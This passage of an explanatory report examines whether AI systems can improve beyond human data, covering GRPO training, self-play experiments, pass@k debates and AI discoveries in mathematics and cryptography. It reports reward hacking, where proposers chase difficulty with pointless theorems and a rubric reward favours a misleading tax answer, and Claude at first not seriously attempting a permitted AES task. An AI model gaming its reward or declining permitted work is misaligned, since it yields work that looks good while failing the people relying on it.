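2. The checker scores each attempt, usually 1 for success and 0 for failure.
3. The training program compares each score with the average for that problem.
4. It adjusts the model so that the tokens of above-average attempts become slightly more probable and those of below-average attempts slightly less.
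5. The adjusted model goes on to the next problems.

In a widely used version called group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, the comparison in step 3 gives each attempt an "advantage",

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{s},$$

where $r_i$ is the attempt's score, and $\mu$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores in its group. Suppose two of eight attempts succeed. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each success has an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. If only one attempt had succeeded, its advantage would have been 2.65. Training therefore strengthens a success most when successes are rare.

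When all eight attempts at a problem succeed or all eight fail, every score equals the mean, so the model learns nothing from them. Problems that a model can solve, but only rarely, therefore take many more attempts to learn from. When a model solves a problem half the time, 99% of groups of eight contain both successes and failures. When it solves a problem once in a hundred attempts, only 8% of groups do, and at once in a thousand, fewer than 1%. This makes the supply of problems at the right difficulty as important as the checker.

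The method gives every token in an attempt the same advantage, so a blunder in a successful attempt becomes more probable along with the good steps. This error mostly averages out over many attempts, because blunders are more common in failed attempts.

### What Go had that language lacks

In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go from the rules alone, starting with random moves. After three days of playing against itself, it won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. AlphaZero then applied the same approach to chess and shogi, and reached a superhuman level in each game within a day. Premise 4 of the dependence argument, that machine-written data is not an adequate substitute for human data, is therefore false for board games.

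The rules of Go determine the winner, and a program that plays against itself has an opponent that improves exactly as fast as it does. Its games therefore keep producing a mix of wins and losses, however strong it becomes. A fixed set of mathematics problems gets easier as a model improves, so the results do not stay mixed.

The first prominent language model to learn mainly by trial was DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek released in January 2025. It is called "Zero" because DeepSeek skipped the stage in which a model imitates worked solutions before reinforcement learning begins. The model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 71%. But it had already been pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens of mostly human text, and it practised on a curated collection of problems with known answers. The "Zero" in AlphaGo Zero has a different meaning, because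 that system learned without any human games.

### Models that set their own problems

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, also removed the human-written problems. One model takes two roles, proposer and solver. As proposer, it writes a short Python program and an input, and a computer runs the program to produce a problem with a known answer. As solver, the model must predict the output, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program that fits a set of examples. The computer then checks the solution by running code.

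In this setup, the proposer can pose problems that it can't solve itself. For example, it can write a loop whose result it can't predict, and running the loop in Python gives the answer. The proposer's reward is $1-s$, where $s$ is the share of attempts in which the solver succeeds, except that the reward is 0 if the solver never succeeds. The reward is therefore highest for problems that the solver solves only occasionally.

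The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter coding model from Qwen2.5, a family of models made by the Chinese company Alibaba. Its average score on programming and mathematics tests rose from 40.2% to 50.4%, 1.8 points above the best comparable model trained on human-written problems, which had used 57,000 of them. The mathematics score alone rose from 23.9% to 39.1%. This training used only programs, so its benefits seem to carry over strongly to mathematics. However, Alibaba's ordinary fine-tuned model of the same size scored 37% on those mathematics tests without this training, so much of the gain may have come from skill the model had already acquired in pretraining.

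Python can't check most questions that a model might invent, so other groups replaced it with a vote or a learned judge. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, have the solver answer each mathematics question ten times and treat the most common answer as correct. If a share $a$ of the answers agrees with it, the proposer earns

$$1 - 2\left|a - \tfrac{1}{2}\right|,$$

less a penalty for repeating itself, so it earns most when about half the answers agree. Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Questioning Language Models*, also use a vote for arithmetic and algebra, but for programming the proposer writes five tests to go with each problem.

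In *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training*, Kuba, Gu and colleagues (2025) train a model on open-ended requests, which have no single correct answer. They score its answers with a reward model, a separate model that predicts which answers people would prefer.

| Experiment | Proposer earns most when | Solver earns | Model size (parameters) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | The solver succeeds rarely, but not never | 1 for an answer that running code confirms | 3, 7 and 14 billion | Average score up 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points |
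| Huang and colleagues | Half the answers agree | 1 for matching the most common answer | 3 to 8 billion | Mathematics average up 2 to 7 points |
| Chen and colleagues | Answers are neither all alike nor all different, or code passes only some tests | 1 for matching the most common answer, or the share of tests passed | 3 billion | Multiplication 79% to 95%, linear equations 44% to 60%, contest programming 32% to 39% |
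| Kuba and colleagues | The solver's answers score badly, but the exchange still makes sense | The reward model's score plus a score for quality | 3 billion | Beats the original model's answers 40.6% of the time, where 33% is parity |

Some of these gains are smaller than they look. Chen and colleagues also trained a control model that was rewarded only for formatting its answers correctly. It scored 55% on linear equations, so formatting could account for about 11 of the 16 points gained there. It scored only 83% on multiplication, so most of that gain must have another cause. The programming test had 123 problems, so a rise of 7 points is about nine problems. The results also use the best score from any point in training, which slightly inflates them.

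The comparison most relevant to the dependence argument is between problems a model sets itself and problems someone else supplies. In *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training*, Kuba and colleagues trained a second copy of their model on an existing collection of instructions. It won 40.9% of the time, almost the same as the 40.6% for the copy trained on requests it set itself. Adding self-play after training on the existing instructions raised the figure to 43.1%, although performance fell on one set of requests typical of chatbot users. A later version of the paper also reports gains in mathematics and coding.

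### What people still supplied

Descriptions such as "zero data" apply only to the last stage of training. All four experiments began with a model that had learned from a vast amount of human text, and two used models that companies had already fine-tuned to follow instructions. Zhao and colleagues chose the programming language and the three kinds of task, and supplied one program, which returns its input unchanged. Chen and colleagues revised their prompts by hand until the model wrote problems in a usable form. Kuba and colleagues used a reward model trained on preference data that people had helped select.

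Systems that learn to search for information also depend on outside resources. The model in *Dr. Zero* (2026) trains without human-written questions or answers, but it needs an external search tool. The method in *Search Self-play* (2025) needs a set of correct answers for the proposer to turn into questions. Both still fit the usual meaning of self-improvement, since Yang and colleagues allow outside checkers and teachers as long as the loop runs without people.

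Nearly everything on this list is human work that already exists rather than new work produced each year. Once a developer has a pretrained model, Python and a good prompt, the loop can run without more human work. The experiments therefore count against premise 4 for tasks that a program can check. None of them tested whether a language model could start with no human data, as Ineffable Intelligence hopes.

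### When the vote is wrong

Huang and colleagues trained the models for longer and found that every one eventually got worse. The smallest, with 0.6 billion parameters, did best after one round of new questions, while a model with 4 billion improved for three rounds before its scores dropped.

A vote rewards the most common answer, whether or not it is right. Suppose a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and one particular wrong answer 60% of the time. The wrong answer will usually win the vote, and training will make it more common. This risk is hard to avoid in R-Zero because its filter keeps questions on which three to seven of the ten answers agree. These questions offer the most to learn, but the vote on them is unreliable.

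*Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) separated the effect of the reward from that of the problems. A 4-billion-parameter model had to predict what a Python program would print, which it could do 14% of the time before training. Some runs rewarded correct answers and others rewarded agreement. Some runs also used a filter that ran each proposed program twice and rejected it if it crashed or gave different results.

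Accuracy rose to between 67% and 71% with the filter and fell below 1% without it, whichever reward the solver received. In the unfiltered runs that rewarded agreement, the solver's answers soon agreed almost perfectly, but nearly all of them were wrong. Training could not correct this, because when every answer in a group gets the same score, the advantages are all zero, which leaves the solver nothing to learn from.

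Rewarding agreement therefore worked nearly as well as rewarding correct answers, as long as the problems were sound. This is plausibly because mistakes on a sound problem, such as wrong eigenvalues, differ from one another and so rarely win a vote. But the filter used Python to check the questions instead of the answers, so even in these runs the model did not learn from its own opinions alone. Nobody has an equivalent filter for questions such as those about converted garages.

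Bad problems also did damage before the test scores showed it. When Pu and colleagues let through 5% of the programs that the filter should have rejected, the gap between the solver's agreement and its true accuracy on the training problems widened from 16 points to 44, but accuracy on the separate test barely changed. Test accuracy was still 65% when they let through 20% of those programs, but below 1% when they let through 40%. A developer who watched only the test could therefore have had little warning of the drop.

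### When the problems stop teaching

Improvement also stopped when the problems were sound and the checker was perfect. In the strictest runs by Pu and colleagues, learning was fast for about 160 steps while the proposer supplied new problems. It slowed while the solver went back over old ones and stopped after about 440 steps, when fewer than 1% of the proposed problems were usable. Letting in some unsound programs made training worse without adding useful problems.

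In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran self-play for much longer than earlier groups had, to find out why it stalls. They used a 7-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had already trained to write proofs in Lean, a language in which a program can check every step. The aim was to prove as many as possible of 3,323 theorems, mostly from existing problems ranging from school to undergraduate mathematics. The proposer wrote easier problems as stepping stones, and the solver attempted both these and the original theorems.

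Self-play stalled partly because the solver's proofs lost variety. Under a common training method, the solver began to give nearly the same proof each time it tried a problem, so it solved each problem either always or never. The proposer received no reward in either case, so it could not learn what to propose. Self-play with this method did no better than ordinary reinforcement learning on the theorems alone.

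The proposer could also find problems that were hard but unhelpful. When its reward depended only on difficulty, over 80% of its theorems eventually had long conclusions of alternatives joined by "or". The solver could prove more of these than of the problems in other runs, but they didn't help it prove the theorems the researchers wanted proved. Counting solved problems would therefore have made this run look better than the others.

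Leaving the proposer untrained avoids this, but the solver eventually learns all it can from the proposer's problems. In the shorter, 100-step runs by Chen and colleagues, the solver scored 93% on multiplication with an untrained proposer and 95% with a trained one. An improving supply of problems may only matter in long training.

### What has kept self-play going for longer

Bailey and colleagues made two changes. They showed the proposer a theorem that the solver had not yet proved and asked it for a simpler, related problem. They also added a guide, a copy of the starting model that scored each new problem for relevance and clarity. The proposer's reward became the difficulty score multiplied by the guide's score, so a hard but pointless problem earned little.

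They projected that this system would eventually prove 67.1% of the theorems, 7% more than ordinary reinforcement learning. Without the guide, they projected 65.5%, a difference not much larger than the projections' uncertainty of about 1.1%. Without either change, self-play did no better than ordinary training. Most of the benefit therefore came from aiming the model's self-generated practice at theorems that people had chosen.

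After 200 rounds, the small model had proved more of the theorems than a version with 671 billion parameters did with four attempts at each. This comparison favours the small model, which had made about 1,600 attempts at each theorem and trained on the results. But the result shows that trial and checking can make up for a great deal of model size when the goal is to solve a fixed list of problems.

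In a position paper, Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, offer a general account of when such loops keep working. They start from the shortest description of a dataset $X$ that a model of limited capacity can give:

$$\min_{P}\left\{\,|P| + \mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{1}{P(X)}\right]\right\}.$$

Here $|P|$ is the length of the rule that the model uses to predict the data, and the other term is the surprise that remains after it has used the rule. Liu and colleagues use the length of the best rule to measure learnable information. A thousand copies of the same sum need only a very short rule, and a list of coin tosses has no rule to find. Useful practice data has a long rule that the model can still discover, so what counts as useful changes as the model improves.

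They argue that lasting improvement has three requirements. Problems must be easier to set and check than to solve, and the setting and checking must improve as the solver does. The model's capacity must grow, through more parameters or longer reasoning. New information must also come in from outside, because a model in a closed loop can only rework what its pretraining data contained.

The requirement that problems be easier to set than to solve explains how a model can teach itself. For example, multiplying two large prime numbers is easy but recovering them from their product is hard, so a weak proposer can set a problem for a much stronger solver. In slides for the paper, Liu and colleagues add that language-model self-play is an automatic curriculum, not a game in the strict sense. That fits the contrast with Go, where the opponent improves automatically.

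The case for the other two requirements is weaker. The researchers report that learnable information varied widely between rounds of one coding experiment, but this does not show that a larger model or outside information would have steadied it. AlphaGo Zero improved greatly with a network of fixed size and no outside information beyond the rules. The two requirements probably matter more for how far a loop can go than for whether it works. The outside information could come from documents or interactive environments, so someone who argues that models can keep improving through trial and checking can accept all three requirements.

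### New abilities, or old ones made reliable?

If trial and checking only brings out what pretraining supplied, then human data sets a ceiling on it. Researchers have tried to settle this with a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. For a problem that it solves with probability $p$ each time,

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k .$$

A model that solves a problem once in a hundred attempts has a pass@1 of 1% but a pass@256 of 92%, which is its chance of succeeding at least once in 256 attempts. Testing with many attempts therefore identifies problems that a model can solve but usually doesn't.

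*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and problems with images. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, an original model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. In another experiment, the share of problems solved in one attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5% during training, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell.

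An invented example shows how both can happen. Suppose the original model solves problem A 30% of the time and problem B 2% of the time. Training raises A to 90% and lowers B to zero. Average pass@1 rises from 16% to 45%, which makes the trained model much more useful, but average pass@256 falls from almost 100% to 50% because the model can no longer solve B.

Lucky guesses do not seem to explain the result. From a set of school mathematics problems, the researchers took 25 of the hardest that the original model could solve and read the reasoning behind its correct answers. For 24 of them, the model had produced at least one sound solution. The researchers found the same pattern in programming, where it is hard to pass a full set of tests by luck. The original model also assigned high probability to the trained model's solutions, although that check used only two problems.

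Yue and colleagues conclude that the reinforcement learning methods they tested do not produce new ways of reasoning. A small model that learned by imitating the written solutions of a stronger one, DeepSeek-R1, did better however many attempts it was given. This gain shows that the small model's own pretraining did not limit what it could learn, but not that the gain came from people, since R1 had itself learned to reason partly by trial.

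Longer and more varied training may enable a model to solve problems that it could not solve before. In *ProRL* (2025), researchers at Nvidia trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, code, science and logic puzzles. They report that it solved some problems that the original model failed to solve however many attempts it made. The gains were largest on tasks where the original model had been weakest. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also argues that such training can take a model beyond its original abilities, by controlling the order of the problems.

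The theorem-proving experiment by Bailey and colleagues supports the same conclusion. Ordinary reinforcement learning failed to prove 1,346 of the theorems in about 1,200 attempts at each. Self-play proved almost 10% of those, or about 130. By then it had used twice as many attempts in total, but it had been making progress on these theorems from the start. Stepping stones can therefore help a model solve problems that ordinary training misses, though the original model might have solved some of them with unlimited attempts.

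No experiment could show that training lets a model write a proof it could never have written before, because even a model that picks tokens at random would eventually write any proof. An ability can only be new within some practical number of attempts, and the number chosen affects the answer, particularly for long tasks. If a task has 20 steps and a model gets each right half the time, it will complete the task about once in a million attempts. If training raises its success rate on each step to 95%, it will complete the task 36% of the time. The ability to complete the task is then new for practical purposes, even though the original model could already do every step some of the time.

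A high pass@k score is also useful only if something can pick out the correct attempt. When a program can do that, the original model can compete with a trained one by making many attempts. Otherwise, one correct answer among 255 wrong ones is of little use, and people mostly want training to make the correct answer the usual one.

Yue and colleagues' findings would support a modified dependence argument, in which there is a limit to how much further training can improve each pretrained model, and only better pretraining data can raise that limit. But all six training methods they compared left the model far below that limit, with a pass@1 more than 40 points lower than the original model's pass@256. Better methods could close much of that gap without any new human work.

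### From small models to the largest ones

Most of these experiments used models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, far weaker than the systems leading companies sell. The longest run, by Bailey and colleagues, generated just over 6 billion tokens, compared with the trillions estimated for R1. A plateau in an academic experiment is therefore poor evidence that a company would reach one at the same point.

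The causes of a plateau are easier to generalize to larger models. A model of any size learns nothing from a group of answers that all get the same score, and a large model's majority answer can also be wrong. Size could change how soon these failures appear. A stronger model may write better problems and notice more of the bad ones, as Bailey and colleagues expect, although they tested only one model size.

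The evidence on whether larger models gain more is mixed. Zhao and colleagues found that they did, and their two larger models were still improving after the smallest had levelled off. Huang and colleagues found that larger models took longer to decline, but their 4-billion-parameter Qwen model gained more than the 8-billion-parameter one, about 7 points compared with about 5. Neither result is enough to predict how a model a hundred times larger would perform.

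Gains in small models may also exaggerate how much a large model could improve. A small pretrained model is often more capable than its score suggests, so almost any training that teaches it to answer properly raises the score. Companies have already trained their best models heavily in this way, so further gains have to come from something harder than formatting.

The most useful test would train two copies of one large model with the same amount of computing, one on human-written problems and the other on problems it sets itself. Small-scale versions of this comparison have had mixed results. For Qwen2.5, the self-set problems of Zhao and colleagues worked better than human-written ones. For Llama 3.1, a model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, they raised the average score by 3.2 points, while human-written mathematics problems raised it by 4.5. Leading developers can run the large version,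 and their continued spending on tasks suggests that self-set problems have not yet replaced the ones people write.

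## What AI systems have found in mathematics and computing

Self-play with small models stalls early. The companies with the largest models rarely publish how they train them, but they do publish what the models find. When a model solves an open problem, the proof was not in its training data, so such results can show whether AI systems get beyond the human work they learned from. In mathematics and parts of computing, the results of 2025 and 2026 leave little doubt that they do. It is less clear what made this possible and how much human work it still required.

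### From competition problems to new programs

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof reached medal standard in 2024 on problems that people had already solved. *Our Days Are Numbered*, a January 2025 post on Computational Complexity, the blog of computer scientists Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch, made the modest prediction that AI would soon be able to check well-written human proofs by translating them into the proof-checking language Lean.

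AlphaEvolve, which DeepMind announced that May, searches for programs instead of proofs:

1. A person supplies a starting program and an automatic checker that can score any program of that kind.
2. AlphaEvolve picks some of the best programs so far and shows them to Gemini, Google's language model.
3. Gemini proposes changes to the code.
4. The checker runs each changed program and scores it.
5. AlphaEvolve keeps the programs that score well and returns to step 2.

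Gemini itself doesn't change during this loop. Only the collection of programs gets better, so the loop is a search and involves no training.

One search found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices (square grids of numbers) with 48 multiplications, as *Strassen, minus one* recounts. The schoolbook method takes 64, and a method that Volker Strassen discovered in 1969 takes 49. Saving one multiplication matters because a program can divide a large matrix into a 4-by-4 grid of blocks, multiply the blocks by the same method, and repeat the trick inside each block. The work for an $n$-by-$n$ matrix then grows as

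$$n^{\log_4 48} \approx n^{2.79},$$

compared with $n^{2.81}$ for Strassen's method. Mathematicians already knew of methods with an exponent of about 2.37, though these are too cumbersome to use, so AlphaEvolve did not set a record for very large matrices.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

By autumn 2026, AI systems were settling questions that whole research fields had built on. One concerned 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether $n$ true-or-false variables can be set to satisfy every condition in a list, where a typical condition is "$x$ or $y$ or not $z$". Trying every combination takes about $2^n$ steps. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed that, for some constant $c > 0$, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least $2^{cn}$ steps in the worst case. This is known as the Exponential Time Hypothesis. If it were true, better algorithms could lower the constant in the exponent,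 but never below $c$.

On 26 October 2026, OpenAI announced an algorithm that does get rid of it. As Fortnow explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), its running time with $m$ conditions is

$$(n+m)^{O(1)}\; 2^{\,O\left(n \log\log n/\sqrt{\log n}\right)} .$$

The exponent is $n$ times a factor that shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows, so it eventually falls below $cn$ for any fixed $c$. The algorithm also counts the solutions, and it works for conditions on any fixed number of variables.

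The factor shrinks extremely slowly. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated from the original paper's settings that the best version of its algorithm tries every assignment unless the input has at least $2^{131071}$ variables and conditions. The visible universe, by comparison, contains roughly $2^{266}$ atoms. The result changes what researchers know about 3-SAT, but it doesn't help anyone solve a real instance.

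Lean checked a version of the proof with a slightly weaker bound, which still refutes the hypothesis. Szeider also confirmed that the statement given to Lean expresses the intended result. Within two days, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had each posted a simpler proof. Impagliazzo and Paturi, who proposed the hypothesis, agreed to study the original proof with Ryan Williams, another complexity theorist. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* calls such manuscripts "raw research data" that experts still have to turn into understanding.

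Anthropic published its own refutation the next day, also checked in Lean. According to Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm on 16 October. The hypothesis had stood for 27 years before two companies' models reached similar results within weeks. One plausible explanation is that the necessary ideas were already in the literature and both models had become good enough to combine them.

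### The exponent of matrix multiplication

AlphaEvolve's 48 multiplications slightly lowered the exponent for practical methods. Mathematicians call the theoretical minimum $\omega$, the smallest number such that an algorithm can multiply $n$-by-$n$ matrices in about $n^{\omega}$ operations when $n$ is very large. For a method with exponent $k$, doubling $n$ multiplies the work by $2^k$. That factor is 8 for the schoolbook method, 7 for Strassen's and about 5.2 at an exponent of 2.37. Since the answer has $n^2$ entries, $\omega$ can't be below 2, and many researchers believed it was exactly 2.

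In October 2026 OpenAI published a method for multiplying $n \times n$ matrices with an exponent of 9/4, which means that doubling $n$ multiplies the work by about 4.8. On 24 November it announced a proof that no method can do better. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) describes the second paper as a 111-page preprint with a partly machine-checked proof. *OpenAI Claims It Has Proved the Exact Limit of Matrix Multiplication* (Faisal, 2026) mentions independent work by Rafael Pass on the same bound. The October method had already been checked in Lean, and people have also worked through it, including Shpilka (2026), who rewrote the argument for other researchers in *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*.

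A loop like AlphaEvolve's cannot produce the November result. Running a program can confirm that 48 multiplications are enough to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices, but no number of runs can show that 47 are too few, because that requires a proof ruling out every algorithm that uses 47.

Earlier in 2026, an OpenAI model had disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Like the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, this result went against expert opinion. In Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*, the Harvard mathematician Melanie Matchett Wood said that people had probably made little progress on the conjecture because they believed it. A system that could only reproduce what people had written would have been more likely to repeat such beliefs than to disprove them.

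### An attack that anyone can run

HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a method of proving who sent a message, and is designed to withstand quantum computers. It had survived two years of expert review as a candidate for a US government standard. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described an attack by its model Claude Mythos Preview that roughly halves the scheme's key strength. For the smallest version, the expected number of steps to recover a key fell from $2^{64}$ to $2^{38}$, a factor of about 67 million. Larger keys are still impractical to break.

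HAWK relies on the difficulty of a problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Earlier researchers had proved that an attacker could exploit a certain kind of symmetry in the lattice if they could find it efficiently, but had not established whether HAWK's lattice had one that could be found efficiently. Several copies of Claude, working together, found such a symmetry. One copy made the key idea work after another had dismissed it as infeasible.

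In *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green points out that Claude's attack on HAWK applied known tools more thoroughly than anyone had before and needed no fundamentally new mathematics. He adds that the attack is easy to check, because anyone can run the code on a weakened version of HAWK and see whether it recovers the key.

Anthropic's second result was much harder to check. Claude improved the best attack on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher, by a factor of 200 to 800. The attack would still take about $2^{89}$ operations, so nobody can run it. Claude had the main idea within about a week, but two researchers, neither of them a cryptographer, then needed nearly a month to convince themselves that it was right. An attack on a simplified version of a third cipher, LEA, runs in under an hour, and Anthropic was soon much more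 confident about it. Even within cryptography, checking a result can take anywhere from an hour of computing to weeks of expert attention. Green adds that models are better at producing results that look real than results that are real, which makes expert attention scarcer.

### How much people directed the searches

People gave the models very little mathematical help during these searches. The table also includes a result on the Riemann hypothesis, the conjecture that all nontrivial zeros of the zeta function lie on one line. Claude raised the share of these zeros known to lie on that line from 41.6% to 67.2%, before a proof found with AI settled the hypothesis in November.

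| Result | People's part in the search | Published effort |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 3-SAT algorithm | None until the core algorithm existed | 14 million output tokens |
| OpenAI's results of 6 October | Usually one prompt to one agent | Computing equal to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro per result |
| HAWK attack | Occasional advice on organising the work, from one researcher who was no expert on lattices | 60 hours, about $100,000 |
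| Simplified AES attack | A few prompts telling Claude to aim higher | A billion output tokens, about $100,000 |
| Zeros of the zeta function | Two prompts from an employee who is not a mathematician | 31 million output tokens |

The figures for OpenAI's October results come from Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026) and Alex Chen's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors* (2026). Finding the core 3-SAT algorithm cost about $1,400, if the model's tokens cost the same as in the AES work. That is a rough guess, because Anthropic doesn't sell access to that model.

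The table leaves out the failures. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems and sorted the results into 372 groups. As Fortnow observed in *Open No More* (2026), that is a success rate of under 10%, and the figure of a few hours' computing per success doesn't include the computing used on the other problems.

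Short prompts could also matter a lot. At first, Claude did not seriously try to improve on the AES attacks, explaining that "this is the most-studied block cipher in existence". The literature gave it good reason to think improvement was unlikely, but this was wrong, and in this case the human record held the model back. The researcher, who had no special knowledge of ciphers, told Claude in one sentence that it tended to assume the task was impossible. Claude then rewrote its own instructions to look for new ideas.

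### The human work behind the results

All these results drew on published research. Anthropic's 3-SAT paper lists 92 references, from the 1971 paper that founded the subject to work presented at a 2026 conference, including several on the octonions, an exotic number system. The list doesn't prove that the model needed every reference, especially since researchers helped revise the paper. An OpenAI proof is a clearer case. Henry Yuen, who studies quantum computing, writes in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* that the proof starts where his own paper left off. It then gets past the limits of his strategy with techniques that specialists in other branches of mathematics probably knew.

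Most human research recombines earlier work, which is also what critics sometimes say is all the models do. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI said much the same of the Erdős result, which used familiar tools in a new way. Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, jokingly implies that most mathematicians, like AI, combine known ideas and write them up badly. If recombination can settle the Exponential Time Hypothesis, then existing papers contain far more than people had got out of them.

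Proof checking depends on human work of a different kind. Lean can check a proof only if someone has defined every object in it. Most Lean proofs take their definitions and basic theorems from mathlib, a library that volunteers have been writing since 2017. Where a library has gaps, even easy steps become laborious. Computational Complexity's *Complexity and Lean* (2026) gives the example of a short formula built from simple logical operations. Any expert can see that a computer can evaluate it quickly, but proving this in Lean for a standard model of a computer is very complicated.

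The post was meant to explain why one of OpenAI's October results, about computing with little memory, had no Lean proof. OpenAI supplied one before the post went up, nine days after the original release. Models can evidently fill some gaps in the libraries themselves, so they may depend less on the volunteers in future. People still have to read the definitions and the final statement because, as Gasarch warns, Lean can correctly verify a theorem other than the one its author intended.

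People also chose the problems. An open question that mathematicians have tried to answer for decades already has a precise statement, a list of failed approaches and good evidence that the answer matters. The self-play experiments with theorems showed how important this is, because models left to pick hard problems increasingly picked pointless ones.

The choice of problem can even reveal part of the solution. In 2026 an OpenAI model proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, sometimes predict infinite speeds. According to Scientific American, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI began working on the problem after learning that he and Levent Alpöge were using a particular method on a related one. OpenAI denies this. If the allegation were true, the proof would still be correct, but the model's success would have depended more on current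 human research than a single prompt suggests.

### What the discoveries imply for the two arguments

AI systems can find results beyond the human record where those results are easy to check. The dependence argument is therefore wrong if it means that models can never know more than people have written down. It could still be right that AI would improve more slowly without new human work. All of these systems used the human record, so they don't show what would happen if it stopped growing.

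Models may now be working through a backlog. Mathematicians have published far more than any one of them can read, and many combinations of their ideas remain untried. Once models have tried the promising ones, progress might again depend on new techniques. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow thinks this is true of P versus NP, the question of whether every problem with easily checked solutions is also easy to solve, and that AI won't come up with the techniques it needs on its own. In December he still told readers of *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) not to expect AI to settle the question soon. He also admits that he didn't foresee AI finding proofs at all, and he has given up predicting what it will prove next.

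Developers could test the backlog theory by giving the roughly 3,600 unsolved problems on OpenAI's list of 4,000 to later models that had no access to human mathematics written after October 2026. If those models kept solving a good share of the problems by building on machine-made results, new human work would look less necessary. If they solved the easy ones and then very few others, that would support the dependence argument, at least in mathematics.

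The discoveries also don't show that the models owe their ability to learning by trial. The companies disclose little about how they trained them, and better pretraining text, reinforcement learning against checkers and more computing during the search could all have contributed. In the work on the zeta function, Anthropic reports that Claude's first 650 ideas all failed. When asked to try again, Claude spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself, which ran thousands of numerical checks, and succeeded. Anthropic describes no training between the two attempts, so the success probably came from a longer and better organised search. The search involved a kind of trial and checking, but it may not have made the model any more capable.

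A discovery does not in itself improve the system that made it. AlphaEvolve's programs, for example, did not change Gemini. Neural networks spend most of their computing on matrix multiplication, but the methods behind the earlier records save work only on impossibly large matrices, so chips do not use them. An exponent of 9/4 likewise describes the work needed for very large matrices. Training the next model on the new proofs would be a more direct way to use them. The 722 manuscripts of October would add little by themselves, compared with the hundred million formal proofs that AlphaProof generated for its own training. The records of how the model searched, including its attempts at the problems it failed to solve, would be a much larger source.

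## Work that no program can check, and a world that changes

Most paid work has no equivalent of the proofs and programs that confirmed AI's discoveries in mathematics and computing. People have to judge whether a report is good, a treatment may take months to show its effect, and a correct answer about tax can become wrong overnight. The dependence argument is strongest for such work, and researchers have tested the trial argument there less often. *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) counts 45 self-improving systems, 31 of which improve against a target that a machine can check exactly, such as a software test or an answer key.

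### Grading against a list of criteria

Reinforcement learning needs a score for every attempt, and where no program can supply one, a language model can. The simplest method is to ask it for a mark out of ten. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, instead gave the grading model a rubric, a list of 7 to 20 criteria for the particular question. AI companies pay professionals to write such lists, but here another language model wrote most of them, working from a reference answer. In one version, the reward was

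$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j},$$

where $c_j$ is 1 if the answer meets criterion $j$ and 0 if it doesn't, and $w_j$ is the criterion's weight. Essential criteria had a weight of 1, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3, while avoiding a known pitfall counted for 0.9.

Suppose a client asks whether she can deduct the cost of a converted garage. The essential criterion is to state the rule, the important one is to ask whether she also keeps a car there, and the optional one is to mention records. The pitfall is to tell her that any converted garage qualifies. An answer that meets all three criteria but also makes this error scores 2.0/2.9, or 0.69. An answer that only states the rule correctly scores 0.66, so training would favour the misleading answer.

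The method still worked better than a plain score. Gunjal and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on part of HealthBench, a collection of medical conversations with criteria written by doctors, and tested it on 1,000 other conversations.

| Training | Score |
|---|---|
| Imitating experts' answers | 20.4% |
| Mark out of ten | 23.9% |
| Mark out of ten, comparing with a reference answer | 31.7% |
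| Machine-written criteria, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Doctors' criteria | 34.8% |
| Machine-written criteria based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

Experts' answers were much more useful as a basis for grading than as examples to imitate, which supports the trial argument. Doctors' criteria were no better than a machine's, so people may not need to write them. But the machine's criteria were about four points better when it had a reference answer, so the answer supplied something the machine lacked on its own.

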